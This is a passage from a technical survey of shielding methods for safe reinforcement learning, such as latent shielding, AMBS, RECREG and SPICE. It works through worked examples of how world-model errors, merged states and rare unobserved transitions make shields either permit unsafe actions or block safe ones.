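| Recurrent model | Previous latent state and action | hₜ, a running memory of the past |
| Encoder | hₜ and the current image | zₜ, a summary of what the image adds |
| Transition predictor | hₜ alone | ẑₜ, a guess at zₜ without the image |
| Decoder | hₜ and zₜ | A reconstruction of the image |
| Violation or cost predictor | hₜ and zₜ | Whether the state is unsafe, or how costly it is |

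The pair (hₜ, zₜ) is the latent state. During training, the program has the real images, so it can compare each guess ẑₜ with the encoded zₜ and adjust the networks to bring the two closer. To imagine a future, it starts from the latent state of the current image, applies an action, computes the next h and samples a ẑ in place of the missing z. It repeats this for each later step. Because the program samples ẑ at random, the same action can lead to different futures.

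Dreamer does not normally include a violation predictor, so the shield adds one, trained on states that an expert, or a rule written by an expert, has labelled as safe or unsafe. The shield can therefore fail even when the model forecasts a crash correctly, because it will allow the action if the predictor labels the crash as safe.

### Latent shielding

He, León and Belardinelli (2021), in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, introduced latent shielding, which checks a proposed action as follows:

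1. Imagine N futures of H steps each. Every future starts with the proposed action and continues with the agent's own policy, plus a little random noise to widen the range.
2. Count the futures that contain at least one predicted violation.
3. If their share exceeds a threshold, reject the action and try the others until one passes. If none passes, act at random.

Following the agent's own policy saves computation because the shield does not plan for actions the agent is unlikely to take. He and colleagues expected this to let the shield look further ahead than an exhaustive search could. In their experiments, however, the shield looked only 2 steps ahead in a grid world, sampling 20 futures, and 6 steps ahead in a task where a car drives towards a cliff, sampling 10 futures.

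Ten sampled futures give a rough estimate of the violation probability even if the model is perfect. With a threshold of 0.15, the shield intervenes when two or more of the ten contain a violation. If an action leads to a violation with probability 0.3, twice the threshold, the shield still allows it in about 15% of checks. If the probability is only 0.05, the shield blocks the action in about 9% of checks.

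He and colleagues switch the shield on gradually. An untrained violation predictor might label every state unsafe. The shield would then stop the agent from exploring, and the predictor would never get the data that could correct it. In the grid world, the shield was therefore off for the first 10 episodes, on in every third episode until episode 20, on in every second episode until episode 30, and on in every episode after that. The threshold also fell from 0.5 to 0.125 during training.

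The agent can have accidents while the shield is off. He et al. call this a necessary sacrifice unless the designer can train the model beforehand, because the agent has to visit unsafe states to learn which states are unsafe. They also replace the agent's reward with a penalty whenever the shield intervenes. The agent then learns to avoid the actions the shield rejects, including harmless ones rejected by mistake.

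### A trained backup policy and a longer view

*Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) removed the gradual schedule and the penalty, and replaced the search for another action with a trained backup policy. This policy learns in the same world model as the agent, but it ignores reward and minimises predicted cost. The cost is a fixed value C for unsafe states and zero for all others.

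They also added safety critics, networks that estimate the future cost from a given state if the agent follows its own policy. The shield simulates 15 steps and adds the critics' estimate at the end, which is meant to extend its coverage to 30 steps. One of their illustrations shows a robot near a conveyor belt that ends in a vat of acid. A look-ahead of two steps doesn't reach the acid, but a critic can learn to assign a high cost to standing on the belt.

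A future counts as safe if its total discounted cost is below γᵀ⁻¹ × C, where γ is the discount factor per step, T is the extended horizon and C is the cost of one violation before discounting. This threshold equals the discounted cost of a single violation at step T. In the 2024 version, C is 10, γ is 0.997 and T is 30, so the threshold is about 9.17.

However, the critics estimate an average cost, and the cut-off treats it as the cost of one definite future. Suppose all the imagined futures end in states from which the agent will crash half the time. An accurate critic gives these states a cost of at most 5, so the shield counts all these futures as safe. The critics therefore extend the horizon only for accidents that are almost certain. The shield also uses the lower of two critics' estimates. Goodall and Belardinelli chose this to prevent over-blocking, but it makes the shield more likely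 to permit unsafe actions if both critics are inaccurate.

### How many futures and how accurate a model

Later in 2023, in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Goodall and Belardinelli named the method AMBS and gave bounds for it. Suppose the estimated probability of a violation within n steps should be within ε of the true probability, except with probability δ. If the shield could sample from the true environment, Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of futures it needs:

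m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

With a learned model, half of the permitted error goes to sampling and half to the model, so the number is four times as large:

m ≥ 2 ln(2/δ) / ε².

The theorem also requires that, in every state, the total variation distance between the model's predicted distribution over next states and the true distribution be at most ε/n. The bound is divided by n because errors can add up from step to step.

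For an error of 0.05, a confidence of 0.95 and 15 steps, the model's one-step error can be at most 0.05/15, or about 0.0033, and the shield must sample about 2,950 futures. With the true environment, about 740 would be enough.

The stated accuracy condition is too weak by a factor of two. The proof compares the distribution of states averaged over all n steps, which roughly halves the accumulated error. But a run is unsafe if an accident happens at any step, so the accumulated error counts in full. If the true environment causes an accident with probability 0.0033 at each step and the model predicts none, the model underestimates the risk over 15 steps by about 0.049. That is almost all of the allowed error of 0.05, and sampling adds further error.

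The argument holds with a stricter limit of ε/2n, or about 0.0017 in this example. The theorem in the 2024 paper implies this limit because it requires the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions, to be at most ε²/2n², or about 0.0000056.

Latent shielding samples 10 to 20 futures, far fewer than 2,950. Even with a perfect model, the first formula bounds the error at only 0.30 for 20 futures and 0.43 for 10, at the same confidence. The Clopper-Pearson interval is tighter, but after 20 futures without a violation it still includes risks up to about 0.17.

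AMBS uses 512 futures, a risk limit of 0.1 and an error ε of 0.09. To allow for the error, the shield accepts an action only if the estimated risk is at most 0.1 − 0.09 = 0.01, or at most 5 violations in 512 futures. The second formula requires about 910 futures at 95% confidence. Using fewer matters little, because 5 violations in 512 already indicate a risk in the model below about 2.3%, which leaves most of the 0.09 margin to cover errors in the model.

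This margin makes the shield block some acceptable actions. If the model is accurate and the risk is 5%, half the limit, about 26 of the 512 futures contain a violation and the shield intervenes. Goodall and Belardinelli mention the opposite choice, accepting estimates up to 0.1 + 0.09, which would tolerate 97 violations. They chose the cautious rule because the alternative, though it would rarely reject an acceptable action, would let many dangerous ones through.

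### What sampling gives up compared with a finite abstraction

Nobody can check the accuracy condition for a neural world model. Goodall and Belardinelli calculate how much data is enough to meet it in small environments, where a program can estimate probabilities by counting. With four actions, four possible next states and a one-step error of 0.0033, the agent has to try each action about 9.3 million times in each state.

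They prove that the world model's error in predicting the real state is no larger than its error in predicting the latent state, provided that the latent state keeps all the relevant information from the past. Training reduces the latent prediction error, so they hope that the bounds apply.

This argument has two gaps. First, training reduces the average error on recorded data, but the theorem needs a bound on the error in every state. Second, the training loss is a poor measure of accuracy. Where the environment is random, even a perfect model cannot fully predict the next image, so the loss stays above zero and does not show how much of it comes from the model's errors.

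In 2024, Goodall and Belardinelli called the accuracy assumption "quite strong" but said it may need to hold only in states that matter for safety. This is reasonable, since a submarine's shield doesn't need to predict the score, but it gives no way to measure the model's error in the states that do matter. They also cite other researchers' results on how much data ensures an accurate model of simpler continuous systems, including linear ones, but those results do not cover Dreamer's networks.

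A computed shield works for any agent because its table gives the risk of each action assuming the safest later behaviour. AMBS estimates the risk assuming the current agent's own later behaviour. Suppose the robot's policy is to go fast at both the junction J and the edge E. Going fast at J then has a risk of 0.02 under that policy, but only 0.01 if a shield makes the robot go slow at E. With a limit of 0.015, AMBS would unnecessarily block going fast at J, even with a perfect model and unlimited samples.

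The limit in AMBS also resets at every step, as it does in the threshold shields of Jansen and colleagues, so the total risk of a long run can rise far above 0.1.

AMBS can also fail because of its backup policy. When the shield rejects an action, AMBS switches to the backup policy without simulating where that policy leads, so the replacement action can be worse than the rejected one. Goodall and Belardinelli say that safety then depends on the backup policy having finished learning, so there are few guarantees early in training. They suggest starting from recorded or expert data, or using a hand-made backup, such as braking, where one exists.

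Even a good backup policy can interfere with the task. Goodall and Belardinelli describe a navigation task in which the agent's best route crosses a hazard. The agent drives towards the hazard, the backup policy brakes, and control keeps switching between the two. To fix this, they subtract the predicted cost from the reward during learning, so that the agent looks for another route. This brings back a penalty, but for predicted accidents rather than for every intervention.

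He et al. had already conceded that latent shielding loses the formal guarantee. They defend it for environments where nobody can write an abstraction by hand or run the real simulator. They also point out that a designer can decode the imagined futures into images to see why the shield intervened.

### Successors in 2025 and 2026

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) changes the futures that the shield samples, so that each starts with the agent's proposed action and then follows the backup policy. At the junction, if the backup policy goes slow at E, the estimated risk of going fast falls from 0.02 to 0.01, and the over-blocking stops. With an accurate model, a badly trained backup policy now raises the estimated risk, so the shield is stricter about the agent's actions.

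RECREG also limits the risk of a whole episode. Each step t has a limit εₜ, and these limits add up to at most the overall limit ε. The simplest choice for an episode of T steps is ε/T at each step. Goodall and Belardinelli state that, for small finite models, the total risk then stays within ε for any agent, provided the backup policy's own risk at the start is below ε.

The theorem leaves out the backup policy's initial risk. Suppose the episode's risk limit ε is 0.1, divided equally among 100 steps, and the robot must begin by crossing an icy patch, where it falls with probability 0.09. This exceeds the first step's limit of 0.001, so the backup policy takes over and makes the same crossing. The agent can still take a risk of almost 0.001 at each of the other 99 steps, which brings the total to about 0.18. The sound bound is the backup policy's initial risk plus the sum of the step limits,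 which can approach 2ε.

Small step limits are also hard to check by sampling. An overall risk limit of 0.1 spread evenly over 1,000 steps allows each step to add only 0.0001. To confirm this with 95% confidence, the shield would need about 30,000 imagined futures at every step, with no violations. For the version of RECREG that uses Dreamer, Goodall and Belardinelli claim guarantees only "under correct model calibration", the same unverified condition as before.

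*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) replaces the neural world model with Gaussian processes, whose predictions come with uncertainty estimates. The shield allows an action if, with high probability, the backup policy can then return the system within N steps to a region already known to be safe. The backup policy can keep the system in that region indefinitely, so the shield does not need a critic to estimate safety beyond the horizon. The check is slow and takes most of the training time if it runs at every step.

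PROSH, the 2025 shield by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, checks actions using risk estimates from a learned critic instead of sampling futures. If the critic's error is Δ and γ is the discount factor for costs, the policy can exceed its cost limit by up to γΔ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.001 allows an excess of about 0.1. The excess shrinks to zero if the critic is a table and the agent explores enough, but a neural critic's error is no easier to measure than a world model's.

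## How model errors become unsafe permissions or over-blocking

The theorems so far limit the size of a model's error, but the kind of error matters too. Most kinds can push a shield in either direction:

| Error in the model | When it causes unsafe permissions | When it causes over-blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong probabilities | Danger looks rarer than it is | Danger looks more common than it is |
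| Merged states | The model averages a dangerous state with harmless ones | The model assumes the worst state in the group |
| A transition that does not exist | It leads to safety and takes probability away from a real danger | It leads to danger |
| Wrong safety labels | A dangerous state has a harmless label | A harmless state has a dangerous label |
| A horizon that is too short | The accident happens after the horizon ends | Never, if the model is correct and the limit is fixed |

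A model can also lack a dangerous transition because the data contain no example of it, which makes the shield too permissive.

Errors in transition probabilities matter only if they shift probability between outcomes with different risks. When they do, point estimates tend to lead to unsafe permissions rather than over-blocking, because a state's risk is the lowest risk among its actions, and the lowest of several noisy estimates is usually too low. Suppose two actions each lead to a fall with probability 0.1, and the robot has tried each one ten times. Each estimate is correct on average, but the lower of the two estimates is about 0.05 on average.

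In a safety game, a false transition can only make the shield stricter, because it gives the environment player one more option. The same is true of an interval model that lets the false transition have probability zero. Point estimates, however, can make the shield more permissive. Suppose the designer's map wrongly lists the goal as a possible result of going fast at the edge E. The program smooths its estimates by adding four imaginary observations of each outcome. After 12 falls in 12 attempts, the estimated risk is 16/20, or 0.8, although the true risk is 1.

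Wrong labels can cause over-blocking as well as hide dangers. If the designer marks E itself as unsafe, the calculated risk of going fast at the junction J is 0.02 instead of 0.01, so a shield with a limit of 0.015 blocks that action.

Shields that sample futures must predict each state's safety label, and the chance of a false alarm grows with the length of the future. If a yes-or-no predictor wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless states, about 1.5% of harmless 15-step futures will contain a false alarm. AMBS accepts an action only if at most 5 of 512 sampled futures contain a violation, so with this predictor it would reject about three in four harmless actions. Goodall and Belardinelli use a continuous cost instead of a yes-or-no label, which lets an uncertain predictor spread one violation over several consecutive states.

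Shortening the horizon can only lower the calculated risk, because an accident within n steps is never more likely than an accident within a longer period. However, a longer horizon gives the model's one-step errors more steps to accumulate.

### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma, introduced by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh in 2002, bounds this accumulation. Suppose that for every state and action, the model's distribution over next states is within total variation distance *a* of the true one. The two distributions then share at least 1 − *a* of their probability.

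Now run the real system and the model side by side from the same state, with the same policy. As long as they are in the same state, their random draws can be paired so that they move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − a. After n steps, they have followed identical paths with probability at least (1 − a)ⁿ. Identical paths contain the same accidents, so the two risks can differ only through the remaining cases:

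|estimated risk − true risk| ≤ 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ ≤ n × a.

This holds for every policy, so it also holds for the least possible risk.

| One-step error a | 15 steps: n × a | 15 steps: 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ | 1,000 steps: n × a | 1,000 steps: 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 10 | 0.99996 |

The simple bound is nearly exact over 15 steps, but over 1,000 steps it can exceed 1, which makes it uninformative. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain that the usual proof counts additional misplaced probability at every step, so the total can exceed 1. They derive the sharper bound from the overlap between the distributions. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) caps the simple bound at 1 and adds a separate term for errors in evaluating the predicted outcome,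 which would include wrong labels in a shield.

Longer horizons need far more data. To keep the error in the estimated risk below 0.01 over 15 steps, the transition-probability error a must be at most 0.00067. For a transition with two outcomes, Hoeffding's inequality then requires about 4 million attempts at 95% confidence. Over 1,000 steps, it requires about 18 billion.

AMBS guards against model errors by subtracting a margin from its risk limit. Suppose the margin is n × a, where n is the number of steps and a is the one-step error. With 15 steps and an error of 0.001, the margin is 0.015, so a limit of 0.02 falls to 0.005. Model error could give a harmless action an estimated risk of 0.015, so the shield might block it.

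### When the bound is too pessimistic

Some models reach the sharper bound. Lobel and Parr give an example with two states. The real system never leaves either state, but the model moves from the first to the second with probability a at each step. A shield's model also reaches the bound if it predicts that a robot never falls when the robot actually falls with probability a at each step.

The bound is too pessimistic when the model's errors have little to do with safety, because a wrong prediction of the score in a video game counts as much as a wrong prediction of a crash. A tighter version multiplies n × a by D, the largest difference in future risk between the states that the model confuses. If the model misplaces a car by a few centimetres and the driver can easily correct the difference, D may be only 0.01. With a one-step error of a = 0.01 over n = 1,000 steps, the bound is then 0.1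 instead of 10.

The lemma also uses the largest error in any state, even one that the agent rarely visits. Suppose the model is exact at J but gives the robot at E a 0.9 chance of returning safely when it goes slow, instead of 0.5. The one-step error is 0.4, so the simple bound over two steps is 0.8. The estimated risk of going fast at J is 0.002 instead of 0.01, an error of only 0.008. Even so, a shield with a limit of 0.005 would wrongly let the robot go fast.

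Many neural models fail the lemma's condition at the first step. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that poor long-range predictions probably come less from errors accumulating than from one-step errors that are not small in total variation. If a model always predicts a position of 5.00 metres and the robot always stops at 5.01, the total variation distance is 1, the largest possible. The lemma then gives no useful bound, even if the nearest ledge is 100 metres away.

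### Allowing for small prediction errors

*Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig, 2022) allows for small prediction errors by assuming that the next state lies within ε of the prediction except with probability δ. Its shield, SPICE, is named after a program verification technique that uses weakest preconditions. A weakest precondition is the least restrictive condition on a program's input that guarantees a required property of its output. For example, if a program adds 1 to a number and the result must be positive, the weakest precondition is that the input is greater than −1.

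SPICE treats the learned model as the program. It approximates the model near the current state with a linear formula and an error range. It starts with the requirement that all states within the next H steps be safe, then works backwards, replacing each future state with the formula that predicts it and assuming the worst error. This gives a condition on the next H actions. SPICE looks for a sequence that meets this condition and whose first action is as close as possible to the one the agent proposed.

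In one of the paper's examples, a car travels at a speed of 0.9, the speed limit is 1, and each step changes the speed by 0.1 times the acceleration, with an error of up to 0.01. For a horizon of two steps, the conditions on the accelerations a₀ and a₁ are

0.91 + 0.1a₀ ≤ 1 and 0.92 + 0.1a₀ + 0.1a₁ ≤ 1.

If the car can only accelerate or coast, SPICE reduces a proposed acceleration of 1 to 0.8.

The same example shows why a long horizon can cause over-blocking. Each extra step adds 0.01 to the worst-case speed. With a horizon of 11 steps, a car that coasts throughout could reach 1.01, so no sequence passes unless the car can brake. The car would reach that speed only if all the errors pointed the same way, but the calculation has to allow for it.

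Anderson and colleagues prove that a system that starts in a safe state is still safe after i steps with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁱ. The argument resembles the simulation lemma, except that small prediction errors don't count. The theorem covers only the first H steps, and H is 5 in most of their experiments. With δ = 0.001, the lower bound is 0.995 after 5 steps. It would be 0.37 after 1,000 steps if the theorem extended that far.

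The paper also gives a formula for the largest δ that meets a chosen safety level, but the formula appears to be misprinted. For a 5% risk over 5 steps, it would allow a model that is wrong 98% of the time. The theorem requires δ to be at most 1 − 0.95^(1/5), or about 0.01.

The proof also assumes that SPICE can always find an acceptable sequence and that the linear formula is valid in every reachable state. Neither assumption is certain to hold in practice. When no sequence passes, SPICE switches to a simple backup controller that cannot always guarantee safety. The random policy that collects the first data has no shield. In three of ten control benchmarks, SPICE had more than 1,000 safety violations during training. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the linear approximation and the short horizon may explain the cases where SPICE did worse than a shield with a learned critic.

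### How one merger causes both failures

Suppose an abstraction merges two states, J and E, into one state, M, perhaps because a sensor cannot distinguish them. The transition probabilities from M then depend on whether the robot is in J or E. Dean, Givan and Leach (2013), in *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes*, record the lowest and highest probabilities in each group of merged states as an interval. They prove that planning for the worst case gives valid bounds for all the original states.

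At M, these bounds are valid but useless. Going slow is harmless at J but leads to a fall half the time at E, so its worst-case risk in one step is 0.5. If the robot doesn't fall, it may return to M, where the adversary can place it at E again, so the worst-case risk rises to 0.75 after two steps and approaches 1 over a longer run. Going fast has a worst-case risk of 1 in one step. A shield with any risk limit below 0.5 therefore blocks both actions, even when the robot is at J and could go slow without risk.

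*The implications of state aggregation in deteriorating Markov Decision Processes* (2024) uses averages instead, weighting each original state by how often the system visits it. Suppose E accounts for 2% of the visits to M in the data. Going fast at M then appears to cause a fall with probability 0.02. The small chance of returning to M raises the total risk only to about 0.0202. With a limit of 0.025, the shield lets the robot go fast at E, even though doing so is certain to cause a fall.

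Averaging can cause over-blocking too. With a risk limit of 0.015, the shield blocks going fast at J, where the true risk is 0.01. It still allows going slow, which has an apparent risk of 0.01 at M but an actual risk of 0.5 at E.

The merged model also does not track how the robot reached its current state. If the robot goes fast from J and is still in M afterwards, it must be at E, so going fast again is fatal, but the model's risk estimate is still about 0.02. *The implications of state aggregation* notes that merging usually destroys the Markov property, under which the next state depends only on the current state and action. *An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning From Abstracted Observations* (2022) shows that samples collected through an abstraction are not guaranteed to be independent, so the usual error bounds for learned models may not apply.

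### The cost of a finer abstraction

Splitting M back into J and E removes both problems but adds one state. Dean and colleagues automate such splits with an algorithm that divides groups until the states in each group differ by at most a chosen ε in their probability of moving to any other group. Any ε below 1 separates J from E, because going fast causes a fall with probability 0 at J and 1 at E.

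A larger ε gives a smaller model but can cause more over-blocking. With ε = 0.05, the algorithm can leave the dry and icy junctions from the earlier example merged, because their probabilities of leading to the edge differ by only 0.038. In the merged model, the worst-case risk of going fast is 0.0195 at both junctions. A shield with a limit of 0.015 therefore blocks going fast at the dry junction, where the true risk is only 0.0005. Setting ε to zero removes this error, but the resulting model can be exponentially larger than a compact description of the system.

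On a grid, the benefit of smaller cells can appear suddenly. In the 2024 pole-balancing example of Brorholt and colleagues, a 20 by 20 grid had every cell marked unsafe, while a 30 by 30 grid gave a usable shield. In another of their examples, a satellite has to avoid several obstacles as it circles a centre. In ordinary coordinates, the shield needed 176,400 cells, took 2 minutes and 41 seconds to compute, and still blocked a large safe area around the central obstacle. With angle and distance as coordinates, the shield needed 27,300 cells, took 10 seconds to compute, and no longer blocked that safe area.

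Splitting a cell in a safety game can only remove false transitions, but with probability intervals a split can temporarily raise the calculated risk. Suppose an action leads from every state in a cell to a danger zone with probability 0.5 and to a safe zone otherwise, but the exact starting state determines which half of each zone it reaches. With undivided zones, the calculated risk is exactly 0.5. If the designer splits both zones in half, each half gets an interval from 0 to 0.5. The adversary can then assign 0.5 to each half of the danger zone, which raises the calculated risk to 1. Splitting the starting cell as well would fix this.

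With six state variables, halving the cell width also leaves each cell with about 1/64 of the observations, so Hoeffding intervals become eight times as wide. For a shield that learns its probabilities by counting, splitting cells can therefore replace over-blocking due to merged states with over-blocking due to scarce data.

### When no action passes

When a shield rates every action as too risky, it must still allow at least one, even if only braking. In that case, the 2026 adaptive shield of Brorholt and colleagues allows the actions whose estimated risk is within a margin κ of the lowest.

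This turns an absolute limit into a relative one. With a limit of 0.02, the shield lets the robot go slow at E even though the risk is 25 times the limit. The robot can reach E by going fast at J, which the shield also allows.

The margin also adds risk. The calculation of r(s) assumes that the agent always takes the safest action afterwards, but the fallback allows actions that are up to κ riskier. Each step under the fallback can therefore add up to κ to the total risk, so 30 steps with κ = 0.01 could add as much as 0.3.

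A fallback can turn over-blocking into an unsafe permission. In the worst-case model of M, going slow has a risk of about 0.97 over five steps and going fast has a risk of 1. Under these cautious bounds, no action meets the limit, so the fallback applies. With κ = 0.05, the two risks are close enough for the shield to allow both actions. The robot can then go fast at E, where it is certain to fall.

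## Dangerous transitions that are missing from the data

Suppose the robot has gone fast at the junction J 100 times, with a 2% chance each time of sliding to the edge E. The probability that it never slid is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. If it never slid, the point estimates of the slide probability and of the risk of going fast are both zero, so a shield that uses them allows the action under any limit, even though the true risk is 1%.

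In a building with 50 such junctions and 100 fast passages through each, the data would, on average, contain no slides at six or seven of the junctions. A point-estimate shield with a 0.5% limit would let the robot go fast at all of those junctions.

A count of zero still limits how likely a slide can be. If the slide probability were above 0.0295, fewer than 5% of such datasets would contain no slide, so 0.0295 is a one-sided 95% upper bound. Half of all slides end in a fall even if the robot then goes slow, so the upper bound on the risk of a fall is about 1.5%. A robust shield with a limit of 1.2% therefore blocks going fast, even though the true risk of 1% is within the limit. After another 24 passages without a slide, the shield would allow it. But if slides occur at their usual rate, the robot needs about 4,000 passages, because the true risk is so close to the limit.

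Smoothing the point estimate also removes the zero, but smoothing and the 1.5% bound both work only if the program lists the slide as a possible outcome.

### Why more samples are not enough

Without such a list, the unexplained 3% of the probability could lead to any state. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, compute a lower bound on the probability of each observed outcome and assume the worst about the remainder. After 100 fast passages that all reached the goal, the remainder is 0.0295, and it counts as a fall. The calculated risk is 3% instead of 1.5%, because the calculation leaves out the fact that a slide stops at the edge first. After 100 slow passages that also all reached the goal, the calculated risk of going slow is 3% too, so a shield with a limit of 1.2% rejects both actions.

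After n passages, the remainder is about 3/n. Because it never reaches zero, the calculated risk over an unlimited horizon is 1 however much data there is, as with the δ in Reed and Lahijanian's model. *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which a system appears to alternate between two states forever. An exit too rare to appear in the data would raise the probability of eventually reaching a third state from 0.5 to 1.

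Daca and colleagues point out that a bounded horizon avoids this problem. An observer who knows nothing about the system can watch many 1,000-step runs and count how many end badly. However, that count applies only to the policy that produced the runs, and a shield has to cover policies nobody has tried.

### Knowing which transitions exist

One way to close the gap is to assume a known transition graph, which lists the possible next states for every action but not their probabilities. Galesloot and colleagues call this a common assumption. With the graph, going slow at J has only one possible result and needs no samples. Going fast has two possible results, and their program gives the slide a small positive probability in the model even if no slide appears in the data.

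The assumption that the graph includes every possible transition is reasonable when the environment is a computer program whose code determines every outcome. Physical limits can also justify part of a graph, for example if a robot cannot travel more than one cell per step. Elsewhere, the assumption depends on the designer having thought of everything that could affect a transition, including a cable on the floor or a door that someone opens from the other side.

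With a robust shield, a designer who is unsure which transitions are possible can add extra ones and accept that the shield will block some safe actions. But if the designer lists a fall as a possible result of every action, the 3% remainder returns and the designer gains nothing from the graph.

Ashok and colleagues need slightly less information, namely the number of possible next states for each action. The program samples each action until it has found that many next states. For going fast at J, this takes about 50 passages on average.

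### Knowing the smallest probability

The other assumption is that every possible transition has at least some known probability p_min. If all n samples of an action led to the same state, the chance of having missed every other outcome is at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ. To bring this below an error allowance δ, Ashok and colleagues require

n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − p_min).

The table shows the result at 95% overall confidence, first for one action and then for a model with 1,000 state-action pairs, with the error allowance split equally among them.

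| Minimum probability | Samples for one action | Samples per action, with 1,000 state-action pairs | Total for all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 986 | About 1 million |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 99,030 | About 99 million |

When the data contain several outcomes, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues add up the lower bounds on their probabilities. If the sum exceeds 1 − p_min, too little probability remains for another transition. This test needs more samples than the formula. With p_min = 0.01 and slides at their usual rate, the robot needs more than 3,000 fast passages before the test rules out a third outcome. Meggendorfer and colleagues describe the same test but give the threshold as p_min, apparently by mistake. A program using that threshold would treat the list of outcomes as complete after a single sample.

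Daca and colleagues call a known minimum transition probability a light assumption in many realistic settings. In chemistry, researchers typically know bounds on reaction rates, and in a model written as a program, they can read the smallest probability from the text. The assumption is much harder to justify for a robot. For example, a normally distributed disturbance with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres would move a robot more than 50 centimetres in a given direction with probability 0.0000003. Detecting that transition would take about 10 million samples of one action, and other dangerous transitions could be even rarer.

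Setting p_min too low makes the shield block too much, or leaves the system without a shield until there is enough data. Setting it too high can remove real dangers from the model. If the designer sets p_min to 0.01 but the true slide probability is 0.005, there is a 22% chance that 299 passages contain no slide. In that case, the program deletes the slide from the model while still reporting 95% confidence.

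Ashok and colleagues compared the two assumptions on 16 benchmark models, giving their program 30 minutes for each. The program narrowed the probability of reaching a target to an interval less than 0.1 wide on all 16 when given the number of next states, but on only 6 when given just the minimum transition probability. On 5 of the other 10, the interval still ran from 0 to 1.

### How a shield limits its own data

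After 100 fast passages without a slide, the robust shield with a limit of 1.2% blocks the action. If the robot always obeys the shield, it never makes the 24 more passages that might lift the block, so a mistaken block becomes permanent.

Point estimates can get stuck in the same way. The robot has an 18% chance of sliding at least once in its first ten fast passages. Half of slides end in a fall, so one slide in ten passages gives an estimated risk of 5%. The shield then blocks the action, and the robot collects no more data that could correct the estimate. If the estimate is too low, the shield allows the action and the robot keeps using it, so further slides eventually correct the estimate, though some of them end in a fall.

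While a shield keeps the robot away from E, the robot collects no data about E. If something pushes the robot there anyway, the shield has little basis for choosing between going fast and going slow.

Brorholt and colleagues observe that their shield cannot distinguish actions that are known to be risky from actions with too little data. A robust shield treats an action with a risk between 29% and 30% the same as one with a risk between 0% and 30%, because both have the same upper bound. This can make the agent less safe as well as less useful. In their simulation of an aircraft avoiding another plane, the agent found an imperfect route early and gathered plenty of data on it. Safer routes looked more dangerous because their risk intervals were wider, so the shield kept the agent on the first route.

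Their main remedy is to explore at random, without the shield, on 5% of steps. When they restricted exploration to allowed actions, the agent stopped trying new actions once the shield had found an acceptable route, and in two of five environments it missed better routes. At J, where random exploration chooses between two actions, the robot would go fast on 2.5% of its visits. Collecting the 24 missing passages would take about 960 visits and cause 0.24 falls on average, provided the robot goes slow at the edge.

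If the data must come from the real machine, no exploration strategy can establish how dangerous an action is without risking accidents. Showing with 95% confidence that an action causes an accident with probability below p takes about 3/p accident-free trials. If the true probability is p, that many trials cause three accidents on average.

Optimistic bounds encourage exploration by allowing an action until the data show that it is too dangerous. If the limit is 1.2% and an action causes an accident 3% of the time, about six accidents would typically occur before the lower bound on its risk rose above the limit. The learned automaton of Waga and colleagues has a similar weakness because it allows actions that the agent has never tried. Brorholt and colleagues suggest starting with an optimistic shield and making it stricter over time, or directing exploration towards rarely tried actions,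 but they leave both ideas for future work.

Waga and colleagues also describe an earlier method called safe padding, which keeps the agent some distance from areas that are dangerous according to its model. This protects against unexpected transitions near a known danger, but not against a danger that is missing from the model.

A simulator that can start in any state, like the one Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use, breaks the feedback loop without endangering the machine, but only if it contains the dangerous transitions.

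### Rare violations in world-model training

A neural world model has no table of counts where a missing transition would appear as a zero. In the grid world of He and colleagues, each training batch contains 2,500 states (50 sequences of 50 steps). If one state in 10,000 is unsafe, about 78% of batches would contain no unsafe states, and a predictor that labels every state safe would be right 99.99% of the time.

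He and colleagues therefore count errors on unsafe states three times as heavily, which makes the predictor more cautious. If the evidence suggests a 25% chance that a state is unsafe, the weighted training loss is lowest at a prediction of 50%. The weighting can cause false alarms, and it adds no information about dangers that never occur in the data.

He and colleagues also gave three agents the same starting image and the same ten actions, and compared their world models' predictions. One agent had trained with the emulator-based shield of Giacobbe and colleagues and had never entered an unsafe state in the grid world. The researchers judged the latent-shielding agent's predictions to be the most accurate. They suggest that the agent with the emulator-based shield had trouble representing unsafe states because it had never been in one. The evidence is thin because they judged the images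 by eye, and they also suggest that learning to detect violations may have improved the latent-shielding agent's model.

According to *When World Models Lie* (2026), such gaps can lead a world model to predict harmless outcomes for unsafe actions, and a safety filter that learns from those predictions becomes overconfident and intervenes too late. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) warns that world models often predict familiar outcomes for unfamiliar inputs. Its filter treats a highly uncertain prediction as a failure, even if the predicted state looks safe. One way to measure this uncertainty is to train several networks and check how much their predictions disagree.

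Disagreement between networks can reveal an unfamiliar state or action, but the slide at J is a rare outcome of a familiar action in a familiar state. Networks trained on the same 100 uneventful passages may all predict that the robot reaches the goal. Sampling more futures doesn't help either, because a model that assigns the slide zero probability will never generate it.

### Rare-event sampling, failure search and changing environments

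Rare-event sampling makes unlikely events more frequent in a simulator, then weights the results to correct for the change. Suppose a slide occurs in a simulated run with probability 0.0001. An engineer can raise the probability to 0.1 and give each slide a weight of 0.001. A thousand runs then produce about 100 slides, as many as a million ordinary runs would. Engineers can use these runs to study what happens after a slide, but not to check whether 0.0001 is the right probability or to discover events that the simulator lacks.

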